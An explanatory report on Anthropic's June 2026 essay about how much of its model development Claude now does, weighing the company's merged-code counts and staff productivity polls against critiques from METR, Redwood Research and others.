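# What Anthropic reported in June 2026 about AI's part in building its own models

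## What the essay claims and how it divides the work of building a model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is an essay about how much of the work of building AI models is now done by the models themselves. Anthropic is the American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that can write prose and computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. The Anthropic Institute, the company's group for studying the effects of AI on society, published the essay on 4 June 2026. The essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, includes internal figures that Anthropic had not published before.

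The essay's main claim is that Anthropic hands a growing share of AI development to Claude and moves faster as a result. It does not claim that Claude could build a model alone. Most of the debate about the essay is over which parts of the work Claude has taken over and how much speed the company gains from it.

### The authors and their data

Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and leads the Institute. Anthropic announced it as a merger and expansion of three research teams: one that stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks its effects on jobs and the economy. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026), the Institute dates from March 2026 and the essay was its first major publication. In the Institute's research agenda of 7 May, Anthropic (2026) had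 promised to share more detail on how new AI tools had sped up its own work, and the essay did so. On the day of publication, Clark summed up the message to a reporter as "AI progress is going to speed up in coming years", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Some of the evidence was already public. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, counted in the time a person would need, that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Favaro and Clark write that Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. They put the current doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. The rise from an hour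 and a half to twelve hours fits that rate, since it is three doublings in a year. For Mythos Preview, the strongest Claude model when the essay appeared, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because the model had come close to the limit of METR's existing tasks.

Scores on two other public tests had climbed in the same way. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates were roughly 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to tell good models apart.

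But a model can do well on tests like these and still change little about how a company works if the staff hardly use it or if it doesn't help with the slowest part of their work. Favaro and Clark grant that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI speeds up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already made the point about AI R&D, the research and engineering by which companies make and improve AI models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they warned that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much of this work AI does in practice, and proposed other things to measure. Outsiders have little else to go on. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

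The essay is one of those voluntary releases. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. It chose what to count and what to publish, and nobody outside the company can rerun most of the counts. Outside reviewers got extensive access that autumn for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this did not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. So it matters how Anthropic obtained each figure and what kind of work the figure describes.

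### Engineering and research

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. To make one, a company runs a program that repeatedly adjusts a vast number of the model's internal settings until it gives good answers. The run uses a great many specialised chips for a long time and can fail in many ways.

Favaro and Clark divide the human work around this process into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. For instance, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She could train a small model on each mix and compare the two. Running that comparison is mostly engineering. Judging whether the question was worth asking, and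 whether a difference between two small models would hold in a large one, is research.

The line between engineering and research is loose, both in the essay and in the work itself. When Favaro and Clark discuss the quality of Claude's code, their example of a task in the most open-ended category is an engineer's search for the cause of crashing training jobs. A training run that keeps crashing appears again later, among the investigations on which they compare Claude with researchers. The labels matter less than how much somebody has decided before the work begins.

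### From a specified task to the choice of a goal

Favaro and Clark describe that by comparing it to a career at Anthropic. A new employee carries out a task that someone else has specified, such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." With more experience, the employee gets a goal and has to find the method, as in "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load." The most senior people choose the goals, answering questions like "What should the team build next quarter?"

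The ladder ranks tasks by how open they are, not how hard they are. Making a piece of code run many times faster may be beyond most programmers, but the task is fully specified if someone has supplied the code, a way to time it and the checks the new version must pass. It is easy to forget this difference when a model gets a very high score.

In the essay, Favaro and Clark claim more for Claude in engineering than in research. In engineering, they write, Claude can take an underspecified problem and figure out how to solve it, so people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, they claim only that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, where somebody has already fixed the question and the measure of success. In both, they report large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

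Favaro and Clark's firm claim for engineering goes one step further than their firm claim for research. An engineer can give Claude the problem of a slow network and let it choose the approach. For a research question without a ready-made experiment, they say only that Claude is "getting better" at proposing experiments and steering an investigation, and they call part of the evidence for this an early signal.

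Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing goals is what counts, and that a system that can't do this is merely a good assistant. They answer that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now excels at that kind of work. Even if its judgement never improves, they argue, each person who sets directions can steer far more work than before. This is plausible, but it rests on a reading of the field's history. The strength of their conclusion depends on how much past progress came from repeated trials and how much from judgement about what to try, which they do not measure.

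### How the work changed between 2021 and 2026

The essay's timeline begins in 2021. Favaro and Clark write that until 2023, work at Anthropic looked like work at any other technology company, with staff writing code and documents on laptops. From 2023 to 2025, employees could ask a chatbot for a short piece of code, copy the answer into a text editor and see whether it worked, but the chatbot did not work directly in the codebase.

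Coding agents changed that in 2025 and 2026, according to the essay. A coding agent is a tool in which a model reads, writes and runs code. It can open the relevant files, make a change, run the tests, read the error message and try again, without a person copying text back and forth. Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview, an early public trial, in February 2025. Coding agents spread well beyond AI companies. In a separate study of Claude Code use, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main website for hosting software, had more than doubled since late 2025.

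In the latest stage, labeled "Today" in the timeline, agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. An engineer who once supervised one assistant may now supervise many agents. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that by August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic.

The boundaries between the stages are approximate. The timeline puts running code under "Today", but elsewhere in the essay Favaro and Clark say that Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it in 2025. They treat that change, and the longer stretches of independent work that followed in 2026, as the two turning points in the company's output.

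### Recursive self-improvement

The timeline ends with an entry dated "20XX?", in which agents become able to build and train models themselves. Favaro and Clark call this recursive self-improvement and define it strictly, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They write that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They say it would also depend on having enough computing power.

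The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term.

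The Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) that some companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps improve AI models, while others use it only for a process that runs without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that in the looser sense it has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Someone using the loose sense can therefore say that recursive self-improvement is already happening, and someone using the strict sense can deny it, even if they agree about everything that happens at Anthropic.

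Clark, who co-wrote the essay, expects the strict version fairly soon. A month before the essay, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast does not follow from the essay's data.

Anthropic tried to measure the distance in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of its three measurements is the share of AI R&D that AI performs. Claude led 26% of the company's model R&D in August, as Huamani reported, up from none in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close direction. A person still chooses the goal in a high-level prompt, so even the work that Claude leads counts as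 finding the method. Anthropic did not say how close it believes it is to a model that needs no prompt.

Favaro and Clark also describe three possible futures, ranging from stalled progress to full recursive self-improvement, and propose that developers and governments build ways to verify a joint slowdown or pause.

### The kinds of evidence

The internal data roughly follow the ladder from the bottom up. For specified tasks and for finding a method, Favaro and Clark count the code that Claude writes, report what staff think of their own productivity, and track how often Claude succeeds in everyday working sessions. They also include a speed test with a fixed goal, which Anthropic repeats with every new model. For more open-ended research, they describe a project that a group of Claude agents ran from hypotheses to results, and a comparison of the next steps that models and researchers propose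 in a real investigation. Brian Calvert and Jun Shern Chan collected the data for the charts. Throughout, the essay also quotes unnamed employees from internal discussions, and Anthropic presents these quotations as individual views.

The simplest of these measures is merged code, which is code that an engineer or an agent has proposed and the company has accepted into its shared codebase. Once it is merged, other people's work starts to depend on it. A count of merged code leaves out part of what Claude writes, such as a script that a researcher uses for a single experiment and then throws away.

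## Counts of the code Claude writes

According to Anthropic's essay, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark attribute this increase to Claude, which now does much of the writing while the engineer directs it and reviews the result.

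Claude could write 100% of the code without engineers producing any more than before. The 80% share is therefore weak evidence of speed by itself, and the argument for a speedup depends mostly on the eightfold rise in volume.

### How Anthropic attributes code to Claude

The share covers lines merged to production, the code that Anthropic's working systems run on. A line counts as Claude's if the company's "attribution pipeline" can trace it to Claude. Favaro and Clark do not explain how the pipeline does this. Anthropic offers its customers a similar measurement. According to the company's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, it connects to GitHub and counts the pull requests (sets of changes proposed for merging) that developers create with and without Claude Code.

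Any count of the code Claude writes needs a rule for code that both Claude and a person worked on. An engineer may rewrite half of a function that Claude drafted, or Claude may correct one line in a file that a person typed. Anthropic has not published its rule, and Claude's share would be higher under a rule that counts all the code it helped write than under one that counts only the code it wrote alone.

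Anthropic calls its figure conservative for two reasons. The pipeline has gaps, so it misses some of the code that Claude wrote. The lines not counted as Claude's also include auto-generated code, which an ordinary program produces from a template or specification. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, a program generated 10 and people typed 10. Claude wrote 80% of all the lines, but 89% of those that weren't auto-generated.

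Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Much of that code never enters the shared codebase, so it isn't counted in the 80% figure.

### The dispute over the 90% figure

The higher figure goes back to March 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Several news articles reported his first statement without this qualification.

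Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with the claim. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines of code and reached 90% on only a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including scripts that run once. He based the 50% estimate on Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, not on a count of the code. He asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more official document, such as a system card (the report on tests and risks that a laboratory releases with a new model), and to say exactly what the number included.

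In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Even the low end was far above the roughly 30% that Microsoft's chief executive had reported for his company in April 2025. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code. Anthropic also uses the 70% to 90% range in its description of its customer metrics, but for code written "with Claude Code assistance", which is a looser standard than code written by AI.

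The figure for May 2026 gives Greenblatt part of what he asked for. It covers only merged lines, and Anthropic says it expects the count to be too low. The figure does not show that Amodei's original forecast was right, because that forecast ran out in September 2025. Greenblatt had guessed that reaching 90% under a reasonable definition would take nine to fifteen months from the forecast. The essay's count came after fourteen months, but it is a lower bound, so the true share could be above or below 90%.

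### The rise in code per engineer

Merged lines per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed more steeply in 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, read the most recent values off the essay's chart as 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He writes that a simple exponential fit would put the rate above ten times the earlier level by the end of June. But these values are a weak basis for extrapolation, because there are only three of them and growth slowed at the end. Output more than doubled from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then grew by less than 40% in the second.

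Favaro and Clark are inconsistent about the baseline. In the introduction they write that engineers ship eight times as much code as "they did from 2021-2025", but in the body they compare with 2024. Output was flat from 2021 through 2024, so averaging those four years gives nearly the same baseline as using 2024 alone. Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output was already rising that year. If it rose in a straight line to 2.5 times the 2024 level during 2025, the 2021 to 2025 average was about 1.2 times the 2024 level, and output eight times that of 2024 is a little under seven times that average. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024, which fits the flat stretch of the chart.

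According to Kwa, the chart divides by the number of "active contributors", meaning anyone who authored code in the previous twelve months. A salesperson who merges one small fix therefore counts as much as a full-time programmer. As coding agents make programming easier for people in other jobs, more of them should enter the count and pull the average down. The average could instead rise if occasional contributors stopped coding and left mostly heavy users, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

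The figure is an average, although the essay refers to a "typical" engineer. A few people who each run dozens of agents could account for much of the eightfold average, and the median engineer may have gained much less. Anthropic has not published the distribution.

### What the other 20% contains

People are very unlikely to be typing the other 20% of the code by hand, given how much output has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, an engineer's average daily output was eight times what it was before 2025, when engineers did not yet have agents. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire earlier output. Engineers would have to type all of that by hand while also directing and reviewing four times as much code from Claude.

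Part of the answer is that Claude's share is "more than" 80%. At 87.5% the remainder would be exactly one unit, and at 95% it would be 0.4. Code that Claude wrote but the pipeline missed also belongs in Claude's share. Auto-generated code probably grows too, since a larger codebase needs more of it. The two counts also cover slightly different things, since one is a share of all code merged in May and the other is an average per person over a quarter. These figures don't show how much code Anthropic's staff still write by hand, which could be a small fraction of the 20%.

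### Longer code for the same result

Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Eight times as many lines would mean eight times as much programming work only if the average line were worth as much as before. Favaro and Clark also say that Anthropic does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but a model can still write more code than anyone wants.

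The best available measurement of this comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. Among the ten developers who completed tasks of both kinds, Kwa estimated that pull requests added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. He calls the central estimate sketchy. If Claude's code at Anthropic were wordier by the same factor, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4 times, or to between 3.1 and 6.6 times across the confidence interval.

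Ten developers is a very small sample, and they used models more than a year older than those behind the essay's figure. It is also unclear how much of the extra length was waste. A longer pull request may contain the same function written clumsily, or tests that the developer would otherwise have skipped.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so that figure should already have included most of the inflation from switching to AI. Output then more than tripled in two quarters. Wordiness could explain that only if the newer models were far more long-winded than the ones just before them, and Kwa's impression is that they are not. His argument is persuasive about the models but weaker about the people using them because, as he notes, researchers who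 produce code very quickly may stop having time to read it, and unread code can become bloated whichever model writes it.

Anthropic reported in January that pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67% as staff took up Claude Code. Lines of code per engineer had risen by about 150% in the last quarter of 2025. If both figures have the same starting point, which Anthropic does not state, the average pull request had grown by about half. That is within the range from METR's trial, although engineers may have been taking on larger changes.

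### Code that nobody would have written before

Compact, correct code can also matter little. When a tool takes ten minutes to build instead of two days, people build tools they would once have done without. Kwa's examples from METR include a complete reworking of a project's statistical methods for one sanity check and a program that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. He also suspects people write more code than is useful because writing it has become more fun.

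In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate "lots of very low value code" with little effort. A reader of Redwood Research's article expected at least a fourfold gain, objecting that engineers at good companies are responsible for what they merge, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had fallen badly. Review does filter out a lot of bad code, but reviewers mostly check whether a change works and is safe to add, so code of little value, such as a dashboard that few people use, can easily pass.

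If people spend their time sensibly, such code must have some value. Kwa reasons that most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speed-up on these marginal tasks. Someone who spends an hour on one instead of on her main work must think the result is worth that hour, and the same task would have taken her up to 25 hours by hand. So code that would have taken an hour to write by hand has at least 1/25, or 4%, of the value of an hour of ordinary coding. This minimum is so low that a large part of the eightfold rise could still be code that adds little.

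Some of the new code is clearly useful, though. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Four years of an engineer's salary would overstate the fixes' value, since the company had left the work undone at that price, but they were worth far more than the time spent supervising Claude.

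Outside Anthropic, the volume of code has risen even faster. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark cite GitHub's figures of about one billion commits (saved sets of changes to a codebase) in 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, or about 14 billion a year. Part of the increase comes from new users, so it does not measure the change in output per programmer. Still, few people would say that the world was getting fourteen times as much useful software, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's smaller multiple.

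### Newer counts from Anthropic

In October 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a further study of the company's staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that the company was producing more code per person and that individual employees' output rose after they adopted agents. Following individuals matters because the essay's chart compares different groups of people. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, notes that Anthropic tripled in size within a year. Many of the engineers behind the 2026 figure were therefore not there in 2024.

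According to the summary, the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The study compared each engineer's output with their own earlier output and adjusted for monthly changes that affected everyone. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents, which makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to better recruits or a busier company. However, the engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just as they started a project that needed a lot of code. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

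Anthropic also counted commits per engineer, which had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Wordy code affects this figure less than it affects a line count, because a function can be added in a single commit whether it has fifty lines or a hundred. The growth in code therefore seems to include many more separate changes, not only longer ones. But the number of commits also depends on working habits, and an agent that saves after every small step will produce more than a person who saves once a day.

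The study is also relevant to low-value code. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month and the same part of the codebase. PyTorchKR reports that engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. If agents were adding many changes that people soon regretted, engineers should have deleted or reversed the agents' code more often. The comparison is less likely to detect code that is unnecessary but harmless, since people have little reason to remove it.

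More merged code may also benefit a company less than it expects. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. Anthropic reports the same bottleneck in its own work. Its count of merged code excludes code still waiting for review, so this problem affects the eightfold figure less than it would affect a count of everything Claude writes.

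Claude's share of merged lines is also far above the 26% of model R&D that it led in August by Anthropic's later measure. Both figures can be right, because when an engineer closely directs Claude through a whole project, the code Claude writes counts toward its share of merged lines, but the project doesn't count as work that Claude led.

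## What Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about how much more they get done with AI. Anthropic reported that the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That is half the eightfold rise in merged code, but Favaro and Clark treat both figures as signs of the same change.

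An engineer's estimate of her own productivity can account for things that a code count misses, such as whether the code she merged was useful and whether Claude also saved her an afternoon of reading error logs. But she has to guess how much she would have done without AI.

### The question and the answers

Anthropic first published the result on 7 April, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Soon afterwards Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the number meant or how seriously Anthropic took it. Anthropic published the wording of the question on 16 April, in its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026).

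Anthropic ran the poll informally on Slack. It asked staff by how much AI had multiplied their output over the past week, compared with having no access to any model. They picked the closest of eight answers: 1 (no gain), 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 and above. An example below the question limited the comparison to core team projects that would have gone ahead even without AI. Anthropic said a quick guess would do, and told anyone who had not made meaningful use of Mythos Preview to skip the question.

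Staff could not choose "4" as an answer. In the system card, Anthropic gives about 4 as the geometric mean of the 130 answers, while the essay calls it the median. A geometric mean of 130 answers is the 130th root of their product, and a few very high answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average. If half the staff had chosen 3 and half had chosen 5, the geometric mean would be about 3.9. The median could be 4 only if exactly 65 people answered 3 or below and 65 answered 5 or above. That is unlikely, so the median was probably 3 or 5 and the essay mislabels the geometric mean. Anthropic describes the spread of answers as wide but has not published it.

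Participation was voluntary, as Anthropic points out, and people who are excited about a new model are more likely to answer a poll about it. The instruction to skip probably also excluded some people who had tried Mythos Preview and found little use for it. Five of the eight answer options were a doubling or more, so someone who thought AI made her 50% more productive had to pick one of the lowest. Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* of staff used steps of 20 percentage points, such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". People tend to take the range of options as a hint about what is normal, so a tripling looks modest on a scale that runs to 20 times.

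The past week may not have been typical either. One employee quoted in the essay describes days when everything works and the job seems fully automated, "but then there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". This is one person's view, but it suggests that an employee's answers could vary considerably from week to week.

Anthropic's confidence in the result has varied. In the Mythos Preview card, as quoted by Redwood Research, the company wrote that it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. Nine days later, in the Opus 4.7 card, it called itself highly uncertain about the number and thought the poll more useful for tracking change over time. This was partly because staff have often moved on to different kinds of work since they used weaker models, which makes a comparison with having no AI difficult. In the June essay, Favaro and Clark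 give no corrected figure but expect that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about exactly what the question covered. They still find it plausible that a significant fraction of the technical staff does its core work several times faster than it could without AI.

### Earlier estimates from the company

Anthropic had asked a smaller group a similar question about Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The 16 respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. These figures are gains, so 100% means twice the output and 700% means eight times.

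The same reader divided 4 by the mean of about 2.5 and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity than Opus 4.6. The data can't support such a precise figure. The reader compared a geometric mean with an ordinary mean, which is always at least as high for the same set of answers. The ordinary mean also comes from only 16 answers, and removing one answer of 700% would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%. Mythos Preview is the stronger model and probably helped more, but some of the rise may come from a change in who responded.

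In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a far lower figure than the doubling that the typical respondent reported in a small staff survey. On a podcast released on 13 February, he said that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", up from perhaps 5% six months before.

They could both be right, because they were talking about different things. Another employee quoted in the essay says people have ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them an order of magnitude faster than before. If a researcher used to spend half her week on implementing and testing, and Claude makes that half ten times faster, her old week's work now takes 55% of the time. She is then working about 1.8 times as fast overall, though she can truthfully report a tenfold gain on her experiments. Amodei's phrase "total factor" suggests he meant the pace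 of the whole company, where the gain will be smaller still because it also depends on how many chips are available for experiments.

### Redwood Research's doubts about a true fourfold gain

Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings of "four times as productive". The strongest is that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration. A much weaker meaning is that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if it had four times as many staff with similar skills. This is weaker because four people often can't finish a piece of work in a quarter of the time. A third meaning is that last week's work, done exactly as people did it, would have taken four times as long without AI. People also sometimes quote the share of work that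 AI does, which, like Claude's share of merged code, is weak evidence of speed.

Anthropic's question is closest to "How long would last week's work have taken without AI?" Restricting it to core projects should exclude some of the work that people do only because AI makes it quick. But the restriction applies to whole projects, so an engineer on a core project may still ask Claude for twenty charts where she would once have drawn two by hand. If she counts the time all twenty would have taken her, she will report a huge gain. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents reason this way and so overestimate their productivity.

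Redwood Research considers the strongest meaning, a true fourfold serial acceleration, very unlikely. If it were true, Redwood estimates that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, after allowing for the part of progress that comes from computing power. That is below the doubling that Anthropic uses as its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Redwood would also move its median forecast for an AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Its own low-confidence guess for the gain from Mythos Preview is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It put the figure at about 1.3 for Opus 4.5, the best Claude model in November 2025.

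These guesses draw partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Redwood Research believes that those who have thought about the question in some detail put the serial acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is useful, but outsiders can check it even less easily than the poll. One commenter complained that Redwood Research would probably not believe a claim of a fourfold gain months later either, and asked what could persuade it. According to its post, it could be persuaded by a survey of employees who clearly understand the different definitions, or by third-party interviews, with the results published. Redwood Research welcomed the details of the poll when they came out in the Opus 4.7 card.

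Commenters on the Redwood Research post also questioned the poll's timing. People who have just received a much better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their day and now take minutes. They take longer to notice the tasks that are no faster and now fill the day instead. Anthropic polled its staff about early versions of Mythos Preview, so this tendency could well have inflated their answers.

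### Felt speed and measured speed

One reason Favaro and Clark discount the poll is METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence for this is the randomised trial of early 2025 that also supplied the estimate of how much longer code becomes with AI. After the trial, the 16 developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it than without it.

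The slowdown is now out of date, but the developers' misjudgement of about 40 percentage points is still relevant, because it concerns people as much as models. One commenter on Redwood Research's post thought that correcting for it would bring Anthropic's fourfold figure down to 1.5 at most, but the arithmetic gives higher numbers. Fourfold output is a gain of 300%, and subtracting 40 points leaves 260%, or 3.6 times. The error can also be treated as a proportion. The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 4 by that gives 2.7. Neither correction is very reliable, because nobody knows whether people misjudge large effects in the same way as small ones.

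METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but in February METR (2026) reported that more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore losing the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks on which they expected it to help most, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound.

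METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, both because of the missing people and tasks and because many developers run several agents at once, so it is no longer clear how much time they spend on any one task. Such trials exposed the error in people's estimates of their own productivity, and they have stopped working well at a time when those estimates have become large.

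METR (2026) also used a method that needs no control group. One of its researchers collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven colleagues had produced in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from roughly 1.5 to 13 times. Anthropic's figure of 4 is well within that range, but the researcher believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower and treats the time savings as a soft upper limit. Many of the tasks may be ones that nobody would have done without AI.

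### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Its questions about value included how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

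The median answer was 3 times for speed and ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for value across three versions of the question. METR had expected value to be lower than speed, since people also use AI for the kind of low-value extra work that inflates the code counts.

Anthropic asked about "output", which could mean speed or value, but METR's impression is that people commonly answer such questions in terms of speed. Anthropic's 4 is therefore best compared with METR's 3 for speed. On that comparison the poll is not an outlier, since Anthropic's staff had a stronger model that March than almost anyone else and know better than most people how to use one. If the ratio of value to speed is the same at Anthropic as in METR's sample, a fourfold gain in speed would correspond to a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times, which is still more than Redwood Research's guess.

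METR's figures also have weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part, even though most participants were paid. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

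The median survey respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The question's wording was the same for each date. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and it refers to about the time when the developers in METR's trial were slower with AI than without it. Those developers were different people doing different work, but their result gives some reason to question how accurate the other two figures are.

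METR advises companies that want to track the acceleration of AI R&D to ask managers or people who study productivity, not individual contributors, about value. In its March poll, Anthropic asked individual contributors about output.

### Whether Claude could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic also asked the 16 staff in the Opus 4.6 survey whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In its February 2026 risk report, it used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI R&D. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the survey in detail.

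The survey had only sixteen responses, and its answer choices were coarse. The lowest probability staff could give for Claude matching a junior colleague within three months was "<50%", which covers everything from impossible to almost an even chance. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that their answers would help to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people nevertheless gave a more optimistic answer about the model, and Anthropic then contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it noted that an employee may find it harder to stand by a worrying answer in conversation. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR agreed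 with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

Most of these faults would make Claude look less capable than it is, whereas the likely errors in the productivity poll make it look more useful. METR's review therefore doesn't support the view that the fourfold figure is too high. But METR's doubt that people can accurately report the effect of AI on their work also applies to the poll.

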